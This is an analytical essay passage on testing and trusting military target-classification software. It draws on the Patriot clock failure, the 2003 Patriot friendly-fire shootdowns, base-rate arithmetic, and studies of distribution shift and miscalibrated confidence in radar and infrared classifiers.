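A deterministic program can have a failure rate, as Butler and Finelli (1993) explain at the start of *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software does not wear out, and it is either correct or incorrect when measured against its specification. But nobody controls the inputs it receives from the world, and some of them trigger its faults, so its errors occur at random.

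Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of engagements. The chance that it gets through *n* independent test engagements without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have just seen *n* clean trials can ask how large *p* could be before such a run became implausible, and the usual cut-off for "implausible" is 5%:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0
>
> *p* ≈ 3/*n* (because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small)

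If *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. That bound is roughly 3% after a hundred trials and 0.3% after a thousand. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 engagements, testers need about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

War does not provide this many trials. Even if all 11 Patriot engagements of the 2003 invasion had gone well, a failure rate as high as about 24% would still have been compatible with that record at 95% confidence (calculated exactly, because the approximation is too rough for so few trials). Most of the evidence therefore has to come from test ranges and simulation.

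The derivation doesn't depend on what is inside the software, so a points system with thresholds needs as many trials as a classifier with a million weights. A manufacturer can run a learned classifier on a million recorded tracks overnight, but it could do the same with Patriot's points system. Someone also has to establish the right answer for every track, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking the answers often takes much longer than running the program.

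The bound also holds only if the trials are independent and representative of real use, and both old cases show how hard this condition is to meet. If the Army had simulated 30,000 Scud attacks in 1990, each against a battery switched on that morning, the clock error would not have caused a single failure. The Army could have reported a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 without any mistake in the calculation, and the battery at Dhahran would still have missed its Scud.

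Oko was hard to test because measurements from the same evening were not independent. Thousands of them would share the same Sun and much the same clouds, so together they would amount to little more than a single trial. At one trial per night, 30,000 trials would take 82 years.

To choose representative conditions, testers need to know how people will use the system, and the engineers relied on the same knowledge when they wrote the rules. The Army expected short runs and fast redeployment, which shaped the code and would have shaped a test programme too. In a summary of its work on data problems in autonomous systems, UNIDIR (2021) warns that such systems won't always perform in real use as they did in testing, and that some failures are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Patriot had already performed differently in use than in testing, but anyone who had asked about 100-hour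 runs could have anticipated its failure.

Very high reliability would take impractically long to demonstrate by testing. Butler and Finelli, who worked for NASA, took a requirement from civil aviation and similar fields of a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. To see a single failure, testers would have to run one copy of such a system for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. Nobody would hold a Patriot battery to that standard, but a nuclear warning system needs very high reliability because it runs all the time and one false alarm could be a disaster. To show with 95% confidence that it gives less than one false alarm a century, testers would have to run it for three centuries without one.

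One shortcut that Butler and Finelli also considered was to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment they reanalysed, a program's failure rate per input was 98% after the first repair and less than 0.1% after the sixth. One would expect this steep early progress if warning systems give most of their false alarms when they are new. But later faults are rarer and so take longer to find. On the fitted trend, engineers would have to remove 23 faults before the program met the aviation standard, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

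Another option is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs and their errors are independent, at least two will fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and their errors coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent. Programmers given the same task apparently tend to make mistakes on the same parts of it.

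Some proposals would check a learned classifier against hand-written rules. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks if both use data from the same radar and their developers made the same assumptions about the battlefield. Checking against a different kind of sensor helps more. The Soviet plan paired the satellites with radars, which work on different physical principles and which sunlight on clouds does not affect.

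This is uncontroversial among specialists in software reliability. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes.

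Engineers can sometimes prove from the code, without relying on statistics, that rule-based software meets its specification, much as they could read a minimum missile speed from the toy rule. This is usually much harder for a large learned model. But such a proof doesn't show that the specification covers the conditions in which the software will be used. A proof that Patriot's clock was accurate enough for a few hours' running would have been correct, but it would not have helped at Dhahran, where the system had been running for much longer.

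### Explaining a failure afterwards

Someone who prefers rule-based weapons could accept all of this and reply that their failures can at least be explained afterwards. In Holland Michel's terms, the Patriot clock was understandable even though its users had not predicted what it would do. GAO took less than a year to trace 28 deaths to a number stored with too few bits, whereas nobody could trace a learned model's mistake to one wrong digit among millions of weights.

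The reply is mostly right, though the Oko alarm is a reminder that hand-written code does not guarantee a settled explanation. Explanations also matter for more than repair. In Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, the group proposes a legal requirement that would rule out certain ways of building weapons. It would also give states a basis for examining new systems during development, and help courts to judge how people had used the permitted ones. In Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a list of legal questions from West Point's centre for the law of war, the first is whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. (A discriminating attack, in this sense, is one that tells military targets from civilians.)

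The ability to explain how code behaves is much less useful before an accident than after one. After a failure, investigators know the time, the target and the state of the machine, and they can trace those values through the code. A reviewer beforehand has no such case to trace. Multiplying a count of tenths of a second by 0.1 looks correct on the page. To see the problem, a reviewer must already suspect that the battery will run for days and that the target will be very fast, and forming those two suspicions is most of the difficulty in finding the error.

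Still, hand-written rules had one real advantage at Dhahran, because the fault could be diagnosed and its effects predicted before the deaths. Israeli recordings showed that the tracking window had shifted by 20% but still contained the target. Engineers found the cause and released a correction within five days. Because the error grew linearly with time, they could also calculate from that one measurement when the battery could no longer track targets. This information was available two weeks before the Scud arrived, though the Army made poor use of it.

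A learned model seldom allows that kind of calculation, so anyone reasoning from Dhahran would underestimate the risk on this point. Engineers who notice that a classifier does slightly worse in light rain usually can't work out from its weights how it will do in heavy rain. They would have to test it in heavy rain to find out whether its accuracy declines slowly or collapses.

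## Patriot in 2003: rules used outside their intended conditions

The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed because it had run for longer than its designers expected. Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, the conditions had changed in a different way: Patriot crews had to find a few missiles among many friendly aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot's role in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, though a battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Between 22 March and 2 April 2003, Patriot crews nevertheless shot down two friendly aircraft, and the pilot of a third fired on a Patriot battery.

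### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force (RAF) Board of Inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members instantly. This happened at 23:48 on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so both dates are correct, but the 24 March date that some authors give is wrong.

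The battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF query got no reply, and they launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The RAF Board says they had about a minute to decide. Hawley's 2007 review of how well the Army had fitted Patriot to its users, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The crew may have had a minute and used less than ten seconds of it, but neither source explains the difference.

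Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile, the lack of an IFF reply and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent towards Ali Al Salem met them. The RAF Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The software applied its rule correctly, but the rule covered some ordinary landings as well as missiles.

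A valid encrypted reply, in Mode 4, would have prevented the engagement. The Tornado's Mode 4 equipment had passed a check before engine start, and an RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft did not report a fault. But the RAF Board found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any query during the mission. The Board thought a power failure was the most likely reason. Some such failures gave no warning in the cockpit, so the crew did not know to follow the procedures for aircraft without IFF.

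All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into the battery's equipment. The RAF Board counted this as a contributory factor. The missing codes may have made no difference that night, because a complete loss of power would have stopped the Tornado from replying in Mode 1 too.

The battery had little other information to check the label against. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. With a wider view of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. The RAF Board thought the poor connection might also have made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes. The late shipment may therefore have weakened two safeguards, in which case multiplying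 their separate failure rates would have greatly underestimated the risk.

The RAF Board also found that the software would probably have changed the label if the Patriot crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. The Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures for returning to base, but the people who wrote them had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. An earlier Government Executive article, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, refers to reports that the jet had missed a zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The Ministry's summary does not mention such a mistake by the Tornado crew.

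### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. This was two days after the Tornado shootdown by the local date; Scharre gives a gap of one day because he dates the shootdown later. According to Government Executive, the crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover, and it wrongly identified the jet as an enemy. By then pilots were afraid of the Patriots, and one quoted in *Machine Failing* complained that "those guys were locking us up on a regular basis."

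The last incident came on 2 April, when a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 who was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Hawley says that the system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. *Machine Failing* explains more specifically that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks", false tracks that looked like the paths of ballistic missiles. This mechanism is plausible but not established, since one of the sources for it is a 2004 paper by Theodore Postol of MIT whose title includes the words "An Informed Guess". The Defense Science Board says that there was often too little data to identify the exact causes of the incidents.

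If Hawley's description is literally right, the software was tracking a real jet and mislabelled it. If the track was a ghost, the classifier received a path that looked like a missile's and labelled it as one. The fault would then lie in the earlier step that turns radar echoes into tracks, and a learned classifier connected to the same radars would receive the same false path.

### What the published rates count

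Sources give two different rates for Patriot's friendly fire. Hawley's 18% is the two shootdowns out of 11 engagements by American units. *Machine Failing* gives 25%, or three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. It counts the F-16 incident as both a friendly-fire incident and an engagement, even though the F-16 fired the missile.

| Rate | Incidents counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Tornado, F/A-18 | 11 engagements by US units |
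| 25% | Tornado, F/A-18, F-16 | The same 11, plus the F-16 incident |
| About 1 in 20,500 | Tornado, F/A-18 | 41,000 coalition sorties |

Patriot labeled the target a ballistic missile in ten of the 11 engagements, and nine of those labels were right. In the other, it labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, the only time that label led to a launch. The ballistic-missile label was therefore fairly reliable when a crew acted on it. One case is far too few to estimate an error rate for the anti-radiation label, but it suggests that Patriot's accuracy varied by label.

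The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, from April 2003, adds that these two jets were the only planes that had been confirmed shot down in the war, so every aircraft that Patriot hit was friendly.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight clear successes and one probable one. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) says that crews carried out these engagements in a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring.

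The same way of working was a poor match for the rest of the war. The Defense Science Board describes the operating protocol as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, in which a crew has no time to examine each track and most of the tracks that look like missiles are missiles. But in 30 days there were only nine missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition sorties. The Board gives the ratio of friendly to enemy objects as 4,000 to 1, though dividing these figures gives about 4,600 to 1.

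A ratio like this can make even an accurate classifier untrustworthy. Suppose that a classifier detects all nine missiles, correctly clears 99.9% of friendly sorties, and labels the rest as missiles:

> False alarms = 41,000 × 0.001 = 41
>
> Correct alarms = 9
>
> Share of alarms that are correct = 9 ÷ (9 + 41) = 18%

A crew that fired at every alarm would be shooting at its own side 82% of the time. In an imaginary heavy attack with 200 missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties, the same classifier would give 200 correct alarms and one false one, so more than 99% of its alarms would be correct. The software and its error rates are the same in both cases. Firing on the label is sensible in the heavy attack and very dangerous in the first case only because missiles make up a smaller share of the objects in the sky in the first case.

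Patriot made two wrong shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, so 99.995% of flights did not end in one. That is a much better record than the imaginary classifier's, but the classifier's 41 errors include every wrong label, while Patriot's two include only those that passed every other check and led to a launch. Nobody has published how many friendly aircraft Patriot mislabelled in 2003 without a crew firing at them.

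The calculation also wrongly treats every sortie as one independent chance of an error. Some aircraft never came within sight of a Patriot radar, so the risk to those that did was higher than 1 in 20,500. Others flew past several batteries, each of which observed them repeatedly. With 60 batteries in the region, the Defense Science Board puts the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. At two million observations, an error rate of one in a million per observation would produce two wrong labels. A manufacturer that promised 99.9% accuracy would therefore have to say whether it meant per flight or per observation, because 99.9% accuracy per observation would produce 2,000 wrong labels in two million observations.

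Errors also tend to come in groups, because aircraft fly in pairs and use the same routes home, and an IFF set that has lost power usually stays silent for the rest of the flight. Even if shootdowns occurred independently, a record of only two would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700.

### Were the rules brittle?

Hawley attributes the 2003 failures partly to brittleness, a sharp loss of performance when a system operates outside the conditions it was built for. In his view, Patriot's developers disregarded this well-known weakness of automated systems and assumed that automation would remove many human errors and reduce the need for training.

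The Tornado is an odd example of brittleness because its flight was ordinary. Jets descend towards their own bases every day, and IFF equipment sometimes breaks. The same flight would presumably have met the same criteria in any earlier year, but by 2003 more friendly aircraft and fewer missiles were flying near Patriot batteries. The broad criteria would have been reasonable if the main danger was missing a missile, but they became a bad choice once nearly everything in the sky was friendly and the crew treated the label as sufficient reason to fire. The brittleness came from the combination of the criteria and how the Army used them.

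A learned model can fail in much the same way when its training data do not match the conditions it meets, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift. For instance, the data might contain equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, while the sky contains thousands of aircraft for every missile. In both kinds of system, the developers' assumptions stop being true, but the label on the screen looks as certain as before. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile and could not tell from it how broad the criteria behind it were.

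Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were written down, as were the speed and height procedures for returning to Ali Al Salem. An engineer with both could have checked before the war whether a jet that followed the procedures, but whose IFF was not responding, would meet the criteria. A learned classifier could classify that one flight, but nobody could read from its weights which other flights it would classify the same way. The RAF Board was also able to identify the faulty criteria and propose tighter ones based on Iraq's missiles. Investigators of a learned model could conclude that the training data should have been different, but they would have to retrain and retest the model to find out whether the change helped.

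This advantage may not have helped much in practice. The Army had already discovered the weakness by watching the system in use, a method that works equally well for a learned model. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a field evaluation in March 2000. In an exercise in April 2002, it again engaged friendly forces in simulation. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had revealed misclassified tracks, that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and that the information did not reach operator training.

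The problems with IFF were also known beforehand. The Defense Science Board says that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it properly. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, transponders, the devices on aircraft that answer IFF queries, had jammed in earlier exercises because they received too many queries. More readable software would not have fixed this problem.

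The rules were also hard to correct after the problem was recognized. The Army wrote a new version of the Patriot software largely in response to the events of 2003. Hawley reports that when the Army tested this version in 2006, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost or wrongly matched tracks, were still "all-too-frequent". He attributes much of this to poorly prepared crews, so the test doesn't show that the new rules were bad, but it suggests that tighter classification criteria would have removed only part of the risk.

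### Would a learned classifier have spared the Tornado?

According to the RAF Board, the criteria drew on the characteristics of anti-radiation missiles. A description of one category can easily include members of another if nobody checks it against them. Engineers who train a classifier to separate missiles from aircraft need examples of both, and the fitting procedure penalises weights that mislabel aircraft. Enough recordings of jets descending to land might have helped such a model draw a better boundary between the two.

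The model's response to the silent IFF would depend on its training data. Mode 4 performed so poorly in exercises that recordings of them would probably include many friendly jets that had not replied, and a model fitted to those recordings could learn that silence is weak evidence of a missile. But engineers might instead use simulated flights in which IFF always worked. A model fitted to those could achieve excellent accuracy by treating a missing reply as very strong evidence of a missile. It would then make the same mistake about the Tornado, and its score on similar test data would not reveal the problem. Engineers could guard against this by adding flights with the replies removed, but they would have to anticipate the problem, as would the people who wrote the Patriot criteria.

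Even a perfect classifier would not have removed all the danger. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the Tornado case, McCarthy (2013) notes that a missile system could presumably fail to classify an aircraft at all and still allow an attack on it. This could happen, for example, under Patriot's "weapons free" status, which allows the software to engage unknown tracks.

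### A verdict for each cause

People still draw lessons about AI from friendly fire before the causes are clear. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, published after another incident in 2026, quotes a retired service member who found it "puzzling" how it could have happened. The lesson would depend on whether the cause was a wrong label, a failed transponder or a missing data link, as it does in the Patriot cases.

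The IFF fault, the missing codes and the lost connection to headquarters are valid analogies for weapons with learned models, because they don't depend on how engineers built the classifier. If the ghost tracks caused the F/A-18 shootdown, they are a valid analogy too, unless a new system also changes how the radars form tracks.

The mismatch between an automatic protocol and airspace full of friendly aircraft could also occur with a learned model, and it is probably the most useful lesson of 2003. The calculation uses only an error rate and a count of missiles and aircraft, so it applies to any classifier. A learned model with a much lower error rate would do better, but a test score could not show that firing on its labels was safe without an estimate of how many friendly aircraft it would encounter per missile.

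The wrong label on the Tornado is a weaker basis for predicting how a learned model would fail. It overstates the risk for a model whose training data include many friendly aircraft with failed IFF, but it is a fair warning about a model whose data include few or none.

The same error makes the fault seem easier to find than it would be in a machine-learning system. An Army reviewer in 2002 could have compared the missile criteria with the landing procedures, but nobody can check fitted weights against those procedures in the same way.

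## Learned classifiers on unfamiliar data

Patriot's rules stayed the same in 2003 while the traffic around the batteries changed. A learned classifier can have the same problem, because its weights normally stay fixed after training, even if the objects it has to recognise change.

### How field data can differ from training data

A classifier takes a sensor measurement *x*, such as an infrared picture, and tries to predict the correct label *y*, such as "tank" or "truck". The training examples follow a probability distribution P(*x*, *y*), which describes how often each picture and label occur together. Pictures and labels in the field follow another distribution, Q(*x*, *y*), and this difference is called distribution shift. Testers who use examples held back from the training data measure the error rate under P, but a crew needs to know the error rate under Q.

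Either distribution can be split in two ways:

> P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*)

Here P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of a label given a picture, and P(*x* | *y*) is the probability of a picture given a label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, classifies shifts by which of these parts changes:

| Kind of shift | Changes | Stays the same | Military example |
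|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (inputs) | P(*x*) | P(*y* given *x*) | Tanks get new camouflage but are still tanks |
| Label shift (class frequencies) | P(*y*) | P(*x* given *y*) | A few enemy vehicles drive among many civilian ones |
| Concept shift (meaning of labels) | P(*y* given *x*) | P(*x*) | An army starts launching rockets from civilian trucks |

In a real war, a classifier's inputs and the correct labels for them can both change. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) mentions surroundings that change as a conflict continues, new uniforms, and new legal definitions. New uniforms change the inputs, while a new legal definition can change the correct label for somebody who looks the same.

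Engineers can correct for changed class frequencies without refitting the model if they know the new frequencies. Suppose that half the training examples were missiles and half were aircraft, and the model gives a track a 95% probability of being a missile, or odds of 19 to 1. If there are actually 1,000 aircraft for every missile, the odds become 19 ÷ 1,000 = 0.019, a probability of about 1.9%. The correction works only if the 95% was accurate on the training data and missiles and aircraft still look the way they did in that data. Patriot's separate sets of point values for peacetime, heightened alert and war look like a rough, hand-written version of the same adjustment.

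A recogniser that sees only an image cannot tell when the same appearance has come to mean something different. If a truck with a hidden launcher looks identical to a delivery truck, a rule and a learned model will both give the two trucks the same label. Someone has to supply other information to distinguish them, such as a report that a rocket was just fired from that spot.

Putting a new camouflage net over a tank changes the classifier's input but not the right answer, and a perfect classifier would still label it a tank. But training checks a model's answers only on the training examples, and the model's answers on other inputs depend on which features it happened to use.

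### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

Training uses whatever features lower the error. If every tank in the training pictures stands on sand and every truck on asphalt, the colour of the ground separates them as well as a gun barrel does. A feature that correlates with the target in the training data but isn't part of it is called spurious. Testing on more pictures from the same collection won't expose the problem, because those tanks stand on sand too.

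Patriot also relied on features that were only correlated with being friendly, such as flying in a particular corridor. But people had chosen those features and could list them, whereas nobody can list the features a large learned model relies on.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how well a network could identify vehicles from the ground around them. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path. MSTAR, the standard set of these pictures for more than 25 years, shows ten military vehicles, and Shaya's network identified the vehicle correctly in 99.1% of the pictures. He then blanked out the middle of every picture, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and retrained the network. It still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

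Shaya credits earlier researchers, who showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods were exploiting the ground in MSTAR images. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) describes a newer collection, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, and criticises MSTAR for this link between target and background. With the vehicles blanked out, the network was still 63.3% accurate on this collection, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

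These figures show that the ground contains enough information to identify the vehicles, but a network trained on whole pictures might ignore it. For evidence that it doesn't, Shaya trained a network on the two plainest scenes, bare soil and sandstone, and tested it in city, factory and woodland scenes:

| What the network saw | Held-back pictures from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
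| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle blanked out | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Only a square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes, the network did better when most of the background was hidden, so the background had been causing some of its errors. But hiding it recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. The visible square was 80 pixels wide and the typical box around a vehicle only 45, so about two thirds of the square was still ground. The vehicles' echoes also change, because trees and buildings hide parts of the vehicles or add echoes of their own.

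Cluttered scenes are harder for any recogniser, but that can't explain most of the drop. When Shaya trained the network on pictures from all five scenes, it got 90.8% right, even though about four fifths of the pictures come from the cluttered scenes. That score may be a little high because the official split between training and test pictures is random, and Shaya notes that pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates.

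In the original benchmark, *ATRNet-STAR*, a network's accuracy in matched conditions was a poor guide to its accuracy in new scenes. Two networks that scored 88.8% and 89.1% in matched conditions scored 21.6% and 33.6% in the new scenes. The network with the highest matched score, 96.4%, fell to 19.5%. An army that chose its classifier by matched score would have picked that network, although four others did better in the new scenes.

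### Confidence that stays high

A warning from the model would make such failures less dangerous. Most classifiers do output a confidence, but it need not fall when the input is strange. Take the toy classifier that separated missiles from aircraft with the formula 0.004 × speed + 0.05 × angle of descent and a threshold of 6. The usual way to turn its score into a confidence is:

> Confidence in "missile" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(6 − score))

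An ordinary missile at 1,500 m/s and 45 degrees scores 8.25, which gives a confidence of about 90%. Suppose the radar wrongly joins the echoes of two aircraft into a single track that appears to fly level at 5,000 m/s. This track scores 20, and the classifier assigns 99.9999% confidence to the missile label, although the training data contained nothing like it. The formula measures how far a track lies from the boundary between the two labels and has no term for its similarity to the training data. Large networks commonly end with a version of the same formula, so they can make the same mistake, though not on every unfamiliar input.

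A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Engineers can check this on data similar to the training data, but the result doesn't carry over to unfamiliar data.

The best-known military example is a US Air Force test of an experimental target recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a talk about the test by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official. The program did well when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile viewed at an angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, in which it had to find several missiles viewed from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its own accuracy at 90%.

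The 90% was therefore the program's own confidence under the new conditions, not its measured accuracy under the old ones, which Simpson didn't give. A crew that trusted the 90% would have expected one wrong label in ten and got seven or eight.

The story is fairly weak evidence. It is a general's spoken summary from December 2021, when Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed it in a news digest, and it includes neither the number of images nor a description of the model. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell which change caused the poor result. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test.

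Simpson blamed the training data. In *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a report for the think tank CSIS, Kuntz lists three general sources of error: the training data, the algorithm, and the user's interpretation of its result. False confidence makes the user more likely to make a mistake, so a fault in the data can cause that mistake as well as a wrong result.

Shaya's more careful measurements make the 25% believable. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that SAR images are very sensitive to viewing angle, sensor and resolution. Shaya tested the effect of angle separately by training networks on images taken from some angles above the horizon and testing them at others, always with the same number of training images. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% at that angle, but their average fell to 58% at 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26%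 at 45 degrees.

The averages fall regularly, but they are not enough to predict whether a particular network would be usable. At a gap of 15 degrees, results ranged from 37% to 73% depending on which angles were involved, including results from networks trained at several angles. With the Patriot clock, by contrast, engineers could predict the failure in advance.

### Infrared measurements

Comparing accuracy before and after a shift in the data can mislead if the new test is harder. Keeping the test images the same and changing the training data gives a fairer comparison, which two recent infrared studies allow.

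Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a detector to find vehicles in infrared pictures taken from drones. They trained it on three collections and tested it on two others. One test collection resembled the training pictures. In the other, the drones flew at 5 to 20 metres, while most flights in the training data were at 40 to 120 metres. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, looked for drones in the sky and could compare two thermal cameras that had filmed the same flights from different viewpoints.

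Both give scores as mean average precision (mAP), which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false alarms. A perfect score is 100.

| Test pictures | Without matching training pictures | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, similar flights (Eker and colleagues) | 50.8 | 67.5 |
| Vehicles, much lower flights (Eker and colleagues) | 25.6 | 52.3 |
| Drones, InfraTec camera (Lenhard and colleagues) | 45.9 | 69.0 |
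| Drones, FLIR camera (Lenhard and colleagues) | 61.4 | 62.5 |

The vehicle scores use a stricter test of whether the detector put its box in the right place, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

The InfraTec and FLIR cameras recorded the same drones at the same sites, yet switching between them had surprisingly unequal effects. A detector trained on InfraTec pictures lost almost nothing on FLIR pictures, but one trained on FLIR pictures lost a third of its score on InfraTec pictures. Smaller changes also caused problems. In one recording, an abrupt change of contrast, apparently from the camera's automatic adjustment, coincided with the loss of a drone that was still visible. In another collection, letters that the camera had printed on the picture set off false detections.

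The detectors also made mistakes on familiar data. Lenhard and colleagues trained seven detectors on the largest collection they used and tested them on other recordings from it. At the confidence threshold in use, every detector missed more than 40% of the drones, and detectors sometimes labelled an aircraft in the background as a drone. Distribution shift therefore does not explain every failure of a learned model.

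### Variation that learned models tolerate

Some large changes do little harm. *ATRNet-STAR* trained networks on one radar frequency band and tested them on another, and the best two still got 85% to 89% right, compared with about 96% in matched conditions. The change of scene lowered their accuracy by roughly ten times as many points as the change of band. A hand-written recogniser that compared each picture with stored patterns of bright spots might well have failed, since those patterns differ between bands, but the benchmark didn't include one. The test of a new band also used the same kinds of scene for training and testing, so the networks may have kept recognising the ground.

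*YOLOatr* (2025) reports up to 99.6% accuracy for a network that recognises military targets in infrared up to 5,000 metres away. The paper does not compare that accuracy with the false-alarm rate, and the example of 41,000 friendly sorties in Iraq shows why the comparison matters.

Better training data can help more than a bigger model. In tests by Lenhard and colleagues, scores on one collection ranged from 65 to 76 depending on the model, and from 13 to 75 depending on the training data. In one test, a detector trained on 18,460 false-colour frames filmed from another drone scored 75, while one trained on 49,741 frames from the test's own collection scored 69, though the second detector placed its boxes more precisely.

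Eker and colleagues doubled the detector's score on low flights, from 25.6 to 52.3, by adding real infrared pictures from the new conditions to the training data. Only 1,028 of those pictures came from low flights, and the detector did not get worse at its original task. An army may have no infrared pictures of a region it has just entered, but it probably has ordinary photographs. Adding greyscale versions of such photographs to the training data raised the score on low flights from 25.6 to 33.7. Adding artificial infrared pictures made from the same photographs brought it to 41.6 at best, still well below the score with real infrared pictures.

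But variety for its own sake may help little. Shaya found that spreading a fixed number of pictures over two or three viewing angles did not improve recognition at a new angle, which depended instead on how close the nearest training angle was. Pretraining on many radar pictures has not been proven to solve the problem either. One network pretrained on about 180,000 of them did worse than Shaya's photograph-trained network in new scenes, although it did better on the official benchmark. A newer version of that network did well on twelve benchmarks, but *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), the paper describing it, acknowledges that these do not establish robustness to a new sensor or resolution.

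### Can software notice that an input is unfamiliar?

A second program can try to flag inputs that the classifier should not be used to classify. The simplest kind flags an input when the classifier's uncertainty is high. Others measure how far the input is from the training examples, usually by comparing the network's internal values, and flag it if the distance exceeds a threshold.

How well a system flags unfamiliar inputs depends on what counts as unfamiliar. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), a study of radar networks, used pictures of known vehicles from a much higher angle, pictures of everyday objects, and random noise. Noise is presumably far easier to flag than a known tank from a new angle, so a high average over all three could hide a poor result on the tank, which is the input a weapon would actually meet.

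*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports results for a different task, outlining objects in pictures. The researchers added blur and noise, and measured how often a wrongly marked pixel had a higher uncertainty than a correctly marked one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 76.5% on clean pictures, 64.8% under mild disturbance and 65.5% under strong disturbance. The quality of the outlines fell from 0.764 to 0.186 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Passing the most uncertain pixels on for checking removed 45.6% of the errors on clean pictures, but only 7.9% under mild disturbance and 25% under strong disturbance. Uncertainty still helped identify errors, but it was much less useful even under mild disturbance. These exact figures cannot be assumed to hold for target recognition.

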